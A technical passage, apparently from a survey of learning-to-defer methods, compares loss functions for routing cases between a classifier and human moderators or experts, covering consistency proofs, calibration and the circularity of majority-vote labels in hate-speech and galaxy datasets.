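Full automation triage is the most useful baseline because it differs from differentiable triage mainly in what the classifier trains on. If differentiable triage outperforms score-based triage, the reason could simply be that it takes the human into account at all. Confidence-based triage also specialises its classifier, but it assumes that humans are equally accurate on every case. Another baseline, surrogate-based triage, is Mozannar and Sontag's method.

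On the test data, differentiable triage had a lower error rate than the baselines at most budgets. It also reached the lowest error rate of any method at any budget on each dataset, at b = 0.8 on Hatespeech and b = 0.6 on Galaxy Zoo. The error rates appear only as curves on a graph, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from specialising.

The best budgets also leave most of the work to people. With b = 0.8, moderators may have to read four out of five tweets, and the classifier has to keep only about 3,000 of the roughly 14,900 training tweets.

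With b = 1, which sets no limit on deferrals, the rejector sent nearly every tweet to the humans. Okati and colleagues inferred that humans were more accurate than the classifier on every kind of tweet. On Galaxy Zoo, the classifier kept some of the images at the same setting, so they concluded that it was better than the humans on some kinds of image.

The conclusion that humans are better everywhere on Hatespeech is a little odd, because the lowest error should then have come at b = 1, not 0.8. The difference may be due to chance. But the allocation compares NLLs, and as the earlier examples showed, that can favour a human who is no more accurate than the classifier. The way the dataset defines a correct answer makes this problem worse.

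### When the annotators write the answer key

The galaxy labels, like the tweet labels, come from a majority vote. When the system defers a test case, the human prediction is a random draw from the same votes that set the label. The most likely human answer is therefore always correct, except in ties.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) describe how they collected the tweets and labels in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. The coders were unanimous on about two thirds of the tweets, labelling 1.3% of all tweets as hate speech, 53% as offensive and 11.8% as neither. The classifier can hardly ever beat the human loss on these tweets. If the other tweets each had three coders, two of whom agreed, a randomly chosen coder would be wrong on a third of them, and the overall human error would be about 11%.

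A good classifier might predict the majority label about that often. Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and reported an overall recall of 0.90, although that score may partly reflect tweets the model had trained on. The finding that humans were better throughout is therefore probably due as much to this classifier and this scoring rule as to human skill.

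The simulated human's answer is drawn from the same votes that set the label, which also makes the human look more accurate than a new moderator would. Suppose there are two labels and three annotators, each right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three agree 52% of the time, and otherwise two outvote the third. One of the three, chosen at random, will match the majority 84% of the time. A fourth person with the same skill will match it only about 74% of the time, because their vote didn't help to decide it. The effect nearly disappears in Galaxy Zoo, which has more than 30 volunteers per image, so it matters far more for Hatespeech.

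More votes don't help when most annotators make the same mistake. Davidson and colleagues found a few tweets where the coders had apparently missed hate speech that the model caught. Under majority labels, a correct prediction on such a tweet counts as an error. The coders also tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators' toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so at least some of the original labels were probably mistakes.

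Such a bias can affect the whole system if the same people label the training data and handle the deferred cases. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, analysed a simple model in which each expert is always right about one group of cases and guesses on the other, with a 50% chance of being right. If three quarters of the experts guess on the same group, a randomly chosen expert is right 62.5% of the time on that group and 87.5% on the other. They proved that the gap doesn't shrink when the system trains on its own combined answers. They propose starting with some outside information about what each expert is good at, such as which moderators write in the dialect of a post.

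The galaxy labels have a similar problem, but it comes from the survey images rather than the volunteers. *Galaxy Zoo 1* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2010) reports that small, faint or distant galaxies tend to look elliptical, and that volunteers label them that way with high agreement. Many are probably spirals whose arms don't show up in the image. About 6% of galaxies belong to groups of similar size and brightness in which a statistical correction changes more than half of the majority labels. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) found clear evidence of the same bias in the project's next round. When a galaxy is mislabelled in this way, a volunteer and a classifier can both be wrong and still be scored as correct.

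*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that using human annotations as the truth implicitly assumes that humans are better than any model trained on those annotations. This assumption can be badly wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a rating task where individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% and an AI rater 87.7%. If the majority vote had been used as the truth, it would have scored 100%, and the AI would have been marked wrong wherever it was right and the majority wasn't.

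None of this necessarily changes the ranking of the five methods, since all were tested with the same labels and simulated humans. The best budgets are much less trustworthy, because they depend on how good the humans appear to be. The overall error rate is also a poor measure of how well a system moderates. Only about 5% of the tweets are labelled hate speech, so a system that labelled all of those merely offensive could still be right about 95% of the time. No one received a deferred tweet in these tests, and Okati and colleagues say it would be valuable to test triage with interventional experiments in a real application.

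A dataset with a separate answer key avoids the circularity. CIFAR-10H adds human annotations to the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures that already had labels. Even if most annotators are wrong about the same picture, the human loss counts their errors. Mozannar and Sontag used the dataset to simulate an average annotator, who was right on 91.0% of the cats and 97.8% of the horses. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) instead uses individual annotators who had each labelled at least 200 images. They hadn't labelled every image, so the researchers estimated the missing answers.

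## Sharing each case by weights

Under hard allocation, a case either trains the classifier fully or not at all, and the rejector comes in only at the end. Soft allocation trains the two together. It replaces the yes-or-no rejector with a probability of deferring, s, which a model computes from x. The loss on each case becomes a weighted average of the classifier's loss and the human's:

L = (1 − s) · NLL_c + s · NLL_h

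On one of the tweets in the first section, the classifier's loss was 0.511 and the human's was 0.223. The weighted loss is 0.367 with s = 0.5 and 0.338 with s = 0.6. A small change in s now makes a small change in the loss, which gradient descent needs. The slope with respect to s is NLL_h − NLL_c, so training raises s wherever the human has the lower loss. The classifier's gradient is multiplied by 1 − s, so the classifier learns less from cases that will probably go to the human.

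The formula is linear in s, so if s could be chosen freely for each case, the best value would always be 0 or 1, which is the hard allocation of Theorem 3 without a budget. In practice, a model with limited flexibility computes s, and many cases get values in between. The system must still choose one party at test time, typically by deferring when s is above 0.5. Under that rule, a case with s = 0.4 counts 60% towards the classifier in training but goes entirely to the classifier at test time.

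### The original loss

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced this loss in *Predict Responsibly*, the paper that gave learning to defer its name. Their rejector is a neural network that takes x and the classifier's output. During training, they drew a yes-or-no decision for each case, with probability s of deferring. A random draw has no useful gradient, so they used the Concrete relaxation, which replaces the draw with a smooth function of s and random noise. Its value can be close to 0 or 1, but it still changes with small changes in s.

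This step isn't strictly necessary for the accuracy loss, because averaging over the random draws gives the weighted formula exactly. It matters more for the fairness term that Madras and colleagues added, which isn't linear in the decisions.

They also found that it sometimes helped to stop the rejector's gradient from flowing back into the classifier, to keep the classifier a good predictor in its own right. The rejector uses the classifier's output as an input, so gradient descent could otherwise change a prediction just to influence the decision to defer. Even with this path blocked, the loss still multiplies the classifier's gradient by 1 − s.

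The fairness term compares two groups, such as black and non-black defendants. It averages the gap between their false positive rates and the gap between their false negative rates, and is added to the loss with an adjustable weight. It uses the whole system's decisions, so a biased human raises the penalty, and the rejector can reduce it by deferring fewer cases from the group that the human treats badly.

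Madras and colleagues tested the approach on two datasets. COMPAS has about 11,000 records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. Heritage Health has about 67,000 patient records, and the task is to predict whether a patient has any of the conditions counted by the Charlson Index, a measure linked to the risk of death. The "human" on both datasets was another neural network with extra information. On COMPAS, that information included whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, which partly reveals the answer. This network had an error rate of 24%, against 29% for an ordinary classifier.

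One experiment made the simulated human inconsistent by flipping its predictions 30% of the time for younger defendants, or for male patients. The trained system deferred fewer of those cases and more of the others. The best systems were more accurate than the classifier or the simulated human alone, and did better on whichever subgroup fared worst. In the other experiments, with an accurate human and a heavily biased one, deferring gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a reject option.

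The evidence for the differentiable loss is narrower. For the accurate human, Madras and colleagues show results from a simpler version because the two versions performed similarly. The simpler version defers whenever an existing classifier's score falls between two thresholds. They show the differentiable version for the inconsistent human, where thresholds can't work because they don't depend on x. No experiment compares the differentiable version with one that uses the same loss but trains the classifier on every case, so the results are stronger evidence for taking the human into account than for specialising the classifier.

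### Averaging probabilities instead of losses

Another soft loss looks almost the same. Let p_c be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, and p_h the probability that the human gives the true label. The mixture likelihood averages these probabilities before taking the logarithm:

L = −log( (1 − s) · p_c + s · p_h )

Papers often call both losses "mixture of experts", but they train the classifier differently. With p_c = 0.2, p_h = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the expected loss of Madras and colleagues is 0.92, and the mixture likelihood gives −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Differentiating the mixture likelihood gives the classifier's usual NLL gradient multiplied by

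(1 − s) · p_c / ( (1 − s) · p_c + s · p_h )

which is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 in this example. Statisticians call this fraction the classifier's responsibility for the case. It is the probability that the classifier supplied the answer, given that the answer was right.

With no binding budget, hard allocation gives this case a weight of 0. The last column below swaps the two probabilities:

| Rule | Weight on the classifier's gradient | p_c = 0.2, p_h = 0.8 | p_c = 0.8, p_h = 0.2 |
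|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 − s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture likelihood | The classifier's responsibility | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hard allocation | 1 if p_c > p_h, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the expected loss, the weight depends on the classifier's performance only indirectly, through s. Under the other two rules, the weight changes as soon as the performance does. Suppose the human has a 0.5 chance of labeling each of two tweets correctly, and the classifier's random starting weights give the true label a probability of 0.6 on one and 0.3 on the other. With s = 0.5, the mixture likelihood gives the tweets weights of 0.55 and 0.38, and hard allocation gives them 1 and 0. The classifier then improves mainly on the tweet where it started out better, which raises that tweet's weight again.

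The rejector adds to the effect. In the example with p_c = 0.2 and p_h = 0.8, training raises s under either soft loss. Once s reaches 0.8, the weight is 0.2 under the expected loss and only 0.06 under the mixture likelihood.

Early specialisation helps a simple classifier if its head start on some cases reflects a real difference between them and the rest. If the head start came by chance from the initial parameters, the classifier may settle on the wrong cases, as in the earlier example with mild and severe tweets. This is less of a risk with the mixture likelihood, because the weight on a case never reaches zero. An untrained classifier that gives each of three labels a probability of a third still gets a weight of 0.25 on a tweet where p_h is 0.99, whereas differentiable triage with b = 1 would drop that tweet.

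The expected loss computes each case's weight from x alone, as the system must do with new cases, while the mixture likelihood and hard allocation also use the true label.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tried both soft losses. They first used the expected loss plus a penalty c for each query to the human, but training was often unstable. They attributed this to the way predictions and deferral probabilities can change abruptly between nearby inputs, which keeps shifting the training signal. Having only one human answer per case may also have contributed, because a wrong answer means p_h = 0, which makes the human's NLL infinite. The mixture's NLL stays finite as long as the classifier has some weight and gives the true label some probability.

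They switched to the mixture likelihood plus c · s. At test time, their system queries the human if s is greater than (1 − s) times the classifier's highest probability. With s = 0.4 and a highest probability of 0.6, the system queries the human because 0.4 is greater than 0.36, even though s is below 0.5.

They also built a version based on the value of information. It uses separate networks to predict the label, the human's answer, and the label given that answer, then estimates from these predictions how useful it would be to query the human. For each version, they compared joint training, in which all the parts learn from the system's loss, with a fixed model that learned the task on its own before they added the query policy.

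One task was to sort galaxies into five classes, with 10,000 training cases and 4,000 test cases. A single volunteer's label served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the truth. The other task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from the CAMELYON16 competition. Pathologists working under time pressure gave the human answers, and the answers of a pathologist with unlimited time served as the truth, though only 127 slides had both kinds of answer.

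The gains below are reductions in total loss (classification errors plus query costs) for the value-of-information version. They cover query costs from 0 to 0.2, with both kinds of error counted equally.

| Task | Network | Average gain from joint training | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
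| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 0% to 2.3% |

Wilder and colleagues concluded that joint training matters most when the model is small. The table fits that, but the results for their simpler version fit it less neatly. On galaxies, that version's reported gains were 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two. Joint training also helped more when they counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. Joint models with two layers of 50 units had tied with the fixed ones before this change, but now did up to 10% better in the simpler version and 4.8% better in the other.

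On the lymph node slides, the joint model did better than the fixed model where the pathologists made most of their errors. More than 68% of those errors fell in a region with only 10% of the slides. The fixed model misclassified 29% of the slides in that region, and the joint model misclassified none. But the joint model made more errors than the fixed model in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. Joint training is meant to produce this specialisation, but the first region held only about 13 of the 127 slides, and the overall loss fell by only 2%.

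### A loss that ignores cases the human gets right

Mozannar and colleagues started from the same mixture and arrived at a loss they call RealizableSurrogate. The probability that the system is right on a case is

(1 − s) · p_c + s · p_h

They gave the model one score g for each label and one more for deferring. Dividing the exponential of the defer score by the sum of all the exponentials gives s. Dividing exp(g_y), the exponential of the true label's score, by the sum over the labels alone gives p_c. Since 1 − s is the labels' share of the full sum, multiplying it by p_c cancels the sum over the labels:

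(1 − s) · p_c = exp(g_y) / (sum of all exponentials)

The training data contain one human answer per case, so they replaced p_h with 1[human right], which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2 gives the loss:

L = −2 log( (exp(g_y) + 1[human right] · exp(g_defer)) / (sum of all exponentials) )

The factor of 2 makes the loss an upper bound on the system's error. The bound also requires base-2 logarithms, but neither the factor nor the base affects which scores minimise the loss.

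Suppose a hate speech tweet has exponentiated scores of 1 for hate speech, 2 for offensive, 1 for neither and 4 for deferring. If the moderator got it wrong, only the hate speech score counts in the numerator, and the loss is −2 ln(1/8), or 4.16. The only way to reduce it is to raise the share of the correct label. If the moderator got it right, the defer score counts too, so the loss is −2 ln(5/8), or 0.94, and raising the defer score alone reduces it. With a defer score of 96, the loss is 0.06, although the classifier still ranks "offensive" above the correct label. Once the system defers such a case firmly, learning to classify it correctly can barely reduce the loss.

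With Mozannar and Sontag's earlier surrogate, by contrast, deferring can't bring the loss close to zero. When the human is right, the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of two shares, the true label's and the defer option's. The two shares can't both be close to 1, so the loss never falls below 1.39, and with a defer score of 96 it is 4.65. This penalty keeps pushing the classifier to fit cases it will never handle.

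The name RealizableSurrogate refers to a guarantee called realizable-consistency. If the chosen class of models contains a classifier and rejector that together make no mistakes, then minimising the loss over that class finds such a pair. The proof multiplies all of the perfect pair's scores by a growing constant. The true label's share then approaches 1 on every kept case, so the loss approaches zero. The loss also approaches zero on every deferred case, because the human is right and the defer score therefore counts. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero, and a pair with zero loss can't make mistakes. For the proof to work, the scaled models must also belong to the class, as they do for linear models and common neural networks.

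The guarantee assumes a perfect pair, which real tasks seldom have, and it covers only the minimum of the loss, which gradient descent may not find. The loss can't be convex, because a convex loss with this guarantee would efficiently solve the linear problem that Mozannar and colleagues proved hard. Training still got close to zero error on their synthetic data. The loss of Madras and colleagues is also realizable-consistent but failed on the same data, so the guarantee alone is little indication of how well a loss trains.

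### Why mixture losses can choose the wrong party

Realizable-consistency applies only when zero error is possible. Plain consistency covers every task but assumes that the classifier and rejector can be any functions. Minimizing a consistent loss then gives the ideal rule, which defers whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the best classifier.

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) argues that the mixture likelihood isn't consistent. Its counterexample has a single input, two possible labels and an expert who is always right. The expert gets slightly less than half the weight, so the system never defers, yet the paper argues that the loss can still be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The proof is mistaken because it applies an inequality for the logarithm in the wrong direction. In this example, the loss is lowest when the expert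 gets all the weight, so the system correctly defers.

Their conclusion is right all the same, and a less reliable human is enough to show it. Suppose that 60% of the tweets with a certain wording are offensive and the rest are not, and that moderators are right 65% of the time whichever label is true. The system should defer. Let a be the combined weight on "offensive", meaning 1 − s times the classifier's probability for it, let b be the same for "not offensive", and let s be the weight on the human. The three add up to 1. With one human answer per case, the expected loss is

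−0.39 log(1 − b) − 0.21 log a − 0.26 log(1 − a) − 0.14 log b

The 0.39, for example, is the share of tweets that are offensive and that the moderator labels correctly, so both a and s count for them. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = 0.45 and b = 0.26, which leaves s = 0.29. The human's weight, s, is below one half and below the weight of the label "offensive", so the classifier predicts instead of deferring, both under a threshold of 0.5 and under the test-time rules of Wilder et al. and Mozannar et al. The system is then right 60% of the time instead of 65%. More data wouldn't help, because these weights are the exact minimum.

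The mixture likelihood scores a combined forecast that the system never makes. Keeping some weight on the labels limits the loss when the human is wrong, so minimizing the loss splits the weight between the labels and the human. A system that must give the whole case to one party doesn't get the protection of this split.

The expected loss isn't consistent either, but it can err in the opposite direction. Like hard allocation, it compares NLLs, so it can favour a human who is less accurate than a calibrated classifier.

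### Getting both guarantees

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues left open whether their loss, or any loss, could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) answered with a family of losses in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. Each loss applies a decreasing function Ψ to a share of the exponentiated scores. This is the true label's share if the human is wrong, and the combined share of the true label and the defer option if the human is right. Choosing Ψ(t) = −log t gives RealizableSurrogate, apart from the factor of 2. They proved that every loss in the family is realizable-consistent under mild conditions.

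They also state that RealizableSurrogate is consistent when x fully determines the human's answer. A small example contradicts this. Suppose that 60% of tweets with a certain wording are offensive and the moderator calls all of them offensive. The loss is then

−0.6 log(a + s) − 0.4 log b

and it is lowest at b = 0.4 and a + s = 0.6, however the 0.6 is divided. One of the minimisers has a = 0.3 and s = 0.3. The largest of the three weights is then b, so the system predicts "not offensive" and is right 40% of the time, when either deferring or predicting "offensive" would be right 60% of the time. The step that fails is the claim that swapping the scores of the two labels, so that the likelier one ranks higher, can't increase the loss. Here the swap raises it from 0.673 to 0.696.

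The proof does work for Ψ(t) = 1 − t, and for any human. This choice drops the logarithm, and the loss becomes

L = 1 − (1 − s) · p_c − s · 1[human right]

which is the chance of a mistake if the system picked its answer at random according to the weights. In the example with the 65% moderators, the expected loss is 1 − 0.6a − 0.4b − 0.65s. It is lowest when s = 1, so the system defers as it should. A loss with both guarantees therefore exists, which settles the wider question from 2023, although RealizableSurrogate isn't that loss.

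The drawback of removing the logarithm is a weaker training signal. The weight on the classifier's NLL gradient is then (1 − s) · p_c, which is 0.1 in the running example with p_c = 0.2 and s = 0.5. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.01, the weight is 0.005, so the classifier barely learns from the cases where it is most wrong. Mao and colleagues also tested a compromise between the two functions that keeps more of the gradient, but it isn't consistent either when the labels are close enough to evenly split. The losses they compared gave similar accuracy on three real datasets.

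The same kind of problem can return when a system has more to decide. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that chooses an expert and also decides whether to buy that expert extra information. A natural soft loss multiplies a smooth term for one choice by a smooth term for the other. Suppose the first expert costs 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and the second costs 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert and buy nothing. But with exponential losses, training compares twice the square root of the product of each expert's two costs, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It picks the second expert because the first has a high cost with the information, even though the system would never have bought it. A loss with one score for every combination of expert and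 information is consistent, but Montreuil and colleagues show that its cost estimates can be needlessly noisy when some of the information is missing from the training data.

### Missing human answers and workload limits

All the soft losses so far need a human answer for every training case. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) relaxes this requirement with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models when part of the data is hidden. Here, the hidden data are which party should handle each case and the answers that some of the humans never gave.

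The expectation step computes each party's responsibility for each case, using the fraction that weighted the gradients in the mixture likelihood. It also estimates the missing answers, with a separate network for each human. The maximisation step then trains the networks, including the one that decides who gets each case, on these estimates, and the two steps alternate.

In their experiments, they removed human answers at random and measured accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs, they simulated two experts who were each reliable on half of the categories. Their method scored 75.4 with every answer available and 71.2 with 70% of the answers missing. With the same share missing, a simple method that skips the missing experts scored 67.7, and the better of two methods that fill in the gaps beforehand scored 66.5. The gains on medical images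 were mostly smaller, at one to three points.

Soft losses also give no direct way to set how many cases are deferred. Madras and colleagues, like Wilder and colleagues, add a penalty for each deferral, and someone has to find the penalty that produces the right workload. Nguyen and colleagues tried to train for a coverage of 20% on CIFAR-100 by adding a penalty for missing the target. With a penalty weight of 1 the classifier kept nothing, with a weight of 50 it kept everything, and searching between those weights didn't give a stable result.

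Their solution adjusts the responsibilities before each maximisation step. It finds the values closest to the original ones that keep every party's average share within set limits. This is equivalent to multiplying each party's responsibilities by a constant, then rescaling so that they sum to 1 in each case. For example, suppose the human's responsibility is 0.8 in one case and 0.4 in another, and the limit on the average is 0.4. Multiplying the human's odds by 3/8 changes the responsibilities to 0.6 and 0.2. The constant enforces the limit, as the threshold does in Theorem 3, but it shifts the responsibilities in every case instead of dropping the cases with the smallest gains.

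The same limits can spread work among the humans. In a test on tissue images with three experts, the classifier kept about a quarter of the cases, and the unrestricted system sent 46% of all cases to the most accurate expert. Dividing the deferred cases about equally among the experts lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) also builds a coverage target into training. Its system can also combine the classifier's prediction with an expert's, and it can learn from several people's noisy labels without needing clean ones.

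In the equations of Nguyen and colleagues, the soft responsibilities train only the network that assigns the cases. The classifier learns from the true label of every case at full weight, so it doesn't specialise. They note that one could equally well train the classifier separately beforehand.

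## Letting every case train the classifier

Many other deferral systems also train the classifier on every case. The main argument for this is that deferred cases still have labels. The classifier can learn what a slang word means from a tweet that goes to a moderator, and the same word may appear in tweets the classifier keeps. Differentiable triage does not use that information. It can also make a poor early allocation permanent, as in the example with mild and severe tweets.

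### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, which Okati and colleagues used as a baseline, treats "defer" as one more label. The network scores each real label and "defer", and the system picks the option with the highest score.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derive the loss in a few steps. "Defer" is never the true category of a tweet, so a deferral counts as a wrong label. To get the system's real error, subtract that charge again and add the human's error instead:

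error = 1[output is not the true label] − 1[output is "defer"] · 1[human right]

As before, 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Since 1[output is "defer"] equals 1 − 1[output is not "defer"], this becomes

error = 1[output is not the true label] + 1[human right] · 1[output is not "defer"] − 1[human right]

The model can't change the last term. The other two are ordinary classification errors, one with the true label as the right answer and one with "defer" as the right answer. Replacing each with its NLL gives the surrogate:

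L = −log q_y − 1[human right] · log q_defer

Here q_y is the true label's share of all the exponentiated scores, and q_defer is the share of "defer".

Rewriting the loss makes the classifier's part easier to see. Let p_y be the probability of the true label among the real labels only. Then q_y = (1 − q_defer) · p_y, and

L = −log p_y − log(1 − q_defer) − 1[human right] · log q_defer

The first term is the classifier's usual NLL. It has full weight on every case, however firmly the system defers it.

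The proof of consistency takes one input x at a time. Let π_y be the probability of label y for that input, and m the human's chance of being right. The expected loss is

−Σ π_y · log q_y − m · log q_defer

The coefficients add up to 1 + m, and a sum of this form is lowest when the shares are proportional to the coefficients. So at the minimum, q_y = π_y / (1 + m) and q_defer = m / (1 + m). The shares have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when m is larger than every π_y, which is the ideal rule. In the earlier example where 60% of tweets were offensive and moderators were right 65% of the time, the shares are 0.36 for "offensive", 0.24 for "not offensive" and 0.39 for "defer". The system correctly defers, whereas the mixture likelihood made it predict.

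This guarantee assumes that the model can be any function, in which case specialised training can't help. It is therefore a weak argument against hard allocation for a simple classifier. Mao and colleagues also proved bounds for restricted classes of models, but those bounds contain an extra term that is generally not zero when the class doesn't contain the best solution.

### Discounting the cases the human gets right

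Mozannar and Sontag recognised that a limited classifier may do better if it ignores some cases, and added a weight α for this purpose:

L_α = −(α · 1[human right] + 1[human wrong]) · log q_y − 1[human right] · log q_defer

With α = 1, this is the original loss. With α = 0, the model gets no reward for the true label on any case the human got right. This is close to hard allocation, except that the discount depends only on the human's answer. Differentiable triage would keep an easy tweet that the classifier handles even better than the human, while α = 0 would discount it.

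Any value other than 1 gives up consistency. Suppose the moderators' accuracy m doesn't depend on the true label, and π is the probability of the likeliest label. The coefficient of that label falls from π to π · (1 − (1 − α) · m), so the system defers whenever

m ≥ π / (1 + (1 − α) · π)

If π is 0.9, the system should defer only to a moderator who is right at least 90% of the time. With α = 0.5 this threshold drops to 62%. With α = 0 it drops to 47%, so the system defers to a moderator who is right half the time on tweets that the classifier would get right 90% of the time.

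Discounting can also distort the classifier. In the earlier example, moderators call all tweets with a certain wording offensive, but only 60% are. With α = 0, only the other 40% count in the classifier's term, so the classifier learns to predict "not offensive". This does no harm while the system defers such tweets, but if a budget forces the system to keep some, the classifier will be right about only 40% of them.

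Even so, a low α can improve accuracy. In 200 synthetic trials, Mozannar and Sontag trained linear models on data with two groups of cases, one of which the human classified by the best possible rule. With α = 0, the system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one that trained its classifier on every case and then compared confidences. It also did as well as a system that was told which group each case belonged to. With α = 0.5 or 1, the advantage over the confidence comparison disappeared, because the linear model was still being trained on cases it couldn't fit.

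The CIFAR-10 experiments used a simulated human who was perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. Setting α = 0.5 was never worse than α = 1 and was up to 1.3 points better. A low α suits this kind of human because deferring too often does no harm on classes the human always gets right.

The best α depends on the task, and retraining a large network for every candidate value would be slow. Mozannar and Sontag recommend training once with α = 1 on most of the data, fine-tuning that model on the remainder for each candidate value, and choosing the system with the highest accuracy on separate validation data.

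### Estimates above 100%

People who use a deferral system may want to know how likely the human is to be right, for example to warn a patient about the risk of a wrong diagnosis. At the minimum of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, q_defer equals m / (1 + m), so the estimate of m is

q_defer / (1 − q_defer)

A human who is always right corresponds to q_defer = 1/2, but a trained network can output any q_defer between 0 and 1. If it outputs 0.55, the human's estimated chance of being right is 122%.

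Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. After they capped these estimates at 1, the average gap between the estimated chance and the actual frequency, known as the expected calibration error, was 7.58%. Using q_defer itself as the estimate was far worse, with errors above 30% in some of their tests.

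The flaw comes from the second term in the rewritten loss, −log(1 − q_defer). In an ordinary NLL for a yes-or-no event, this term would count only when the human is wrong. Here it counts every time, which pulls q_defer below the human's real accuracy. Verma and Nalisnick give the example of two equally likely labels, where the classifier can only guess, and a human who is never wrong. The ideal shares are 1/4 for each label and only 1/2 for deferring.

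Their remedy, one-vs-all, trains a separate yes-or-no predictor for each label and another for whether the human is right. Each predictor turns its score g into a probability, σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The loss adds up their NLLs:

L = −log σ(g_y) − Σ log(1 − σ(g_k)) − NLL of "human right"

The sum runs over every wrong label k. Each part of the loss is lowest when its estimate equals the true probability of its event, so comparing the estimates gives the ideal rule, and the loss is consistent. The estimate for the human now lies between 0 and 1 by construction. In the CIFAR-10 test, the calibration error fell to 3.01%.

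One-vs-all also estimated the human's risk of error much better on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The simulated human was a network that also received patient details such as age. The distance Verma and Nalisnick measured between the predicted and true distributions of its errors was 26.7 with the original loss and 8.0 with one-vs-all. Accuracy didn't fall in their tests. However, the label probabilities need not add up to 1, and the method may perform poorly when data are scarce or some labels are very rare.

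The consistency proof holds despite the calibration flaw, because following the ideal rule only requires the right option to have the highest score, but calibration matters once someone uses the probabilities themselves.

### How the extra label can weaken the classifier

An extra label can also make the classifier worse at its own task, a problem called underfitting. Researchers first noticed this in systems that add a fixed penalty c to each deferral, for example to account for a moderator's time. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss gives each option a weight equal to the difference between its penalty and the largest penalty. If the moderator is wrong, deferring has the largest penalty, 1 + c. A wrong label has a penalty of only 1, so it gets a weight of c. The loss therefore rewards every wrong label because deferring would have been worse.

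On average, this adds c · (1 − m) to the coefficient of each label. The order of the options stays correct, but the total extra weight grows with the number of labels. Suppose there are 100 labels, c is 0.1, the human is right half the time, and one label is certain to be correct. Adding the cost lowers that label's ideal share from 67% to 16%, because most of the rest goes to the 99 wrong labels.

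*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) credits Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) with discovering this effect, which they corrected after training. A 2024 method removes the extra weight during training. Neither method addresses the next problem Liu and colleagues found, which occurs even without a deferral cost.

If there are several experts, each gets its own "defer" score, and the loss adds a term for every expert who was right. A label's ideal share is π_y divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. With one expert who is right 85% of the time, a label with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.1 have ideal shares 43 percentage points apart. With 20 such experts, the gap is 4 points. The more likely label still has nine times the share of the other, so a perfect model would rank them correctly, but a small error in the estimated shares can now reverse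 their order.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with simulated experts who each specialised in a few dog breeds. An additional expert can't hurt an ideal system, which could simply ignore them. Yet the error rate rose as they added experts, as the first two rows show:

| Loss | Error with 4 experts | Error with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra labels | 42.7% | 48.0% |
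| One-vs-all | 45.8% | 66.6% |
| Extra labels with PiCCE | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| One-vs-all with PiCCE | 42.4% | 42.3% |

The shrinking gap can't be the whole explanation, because one-vs-all deteriorated most even though its ideal probability for a label doesn't depend on the experts. A likely reason is that all the predictors share the same network. Each new expert adds a term to the loss, and those terms compete with the classifier for the shared layers.

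*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* identifies another cause in the extra-label loss, which gives a case more weight in training the more experts got it right. If six of eight experts were right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Cases that many experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice between classifier and expert matters least.

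### Two remedies from 2026

PiCCE, short for "pick the confident and correct expert", is the method in the last two rows of the table. For each training case, it looks only at the experts who were right and rewards the one with the highest current score:

L = −log q_y − log q_j*

Here j* is the chosen expert, and the second term drops out if every expert was wrong. The divisor in the ideal shares is now 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so it cannot exceed 2.

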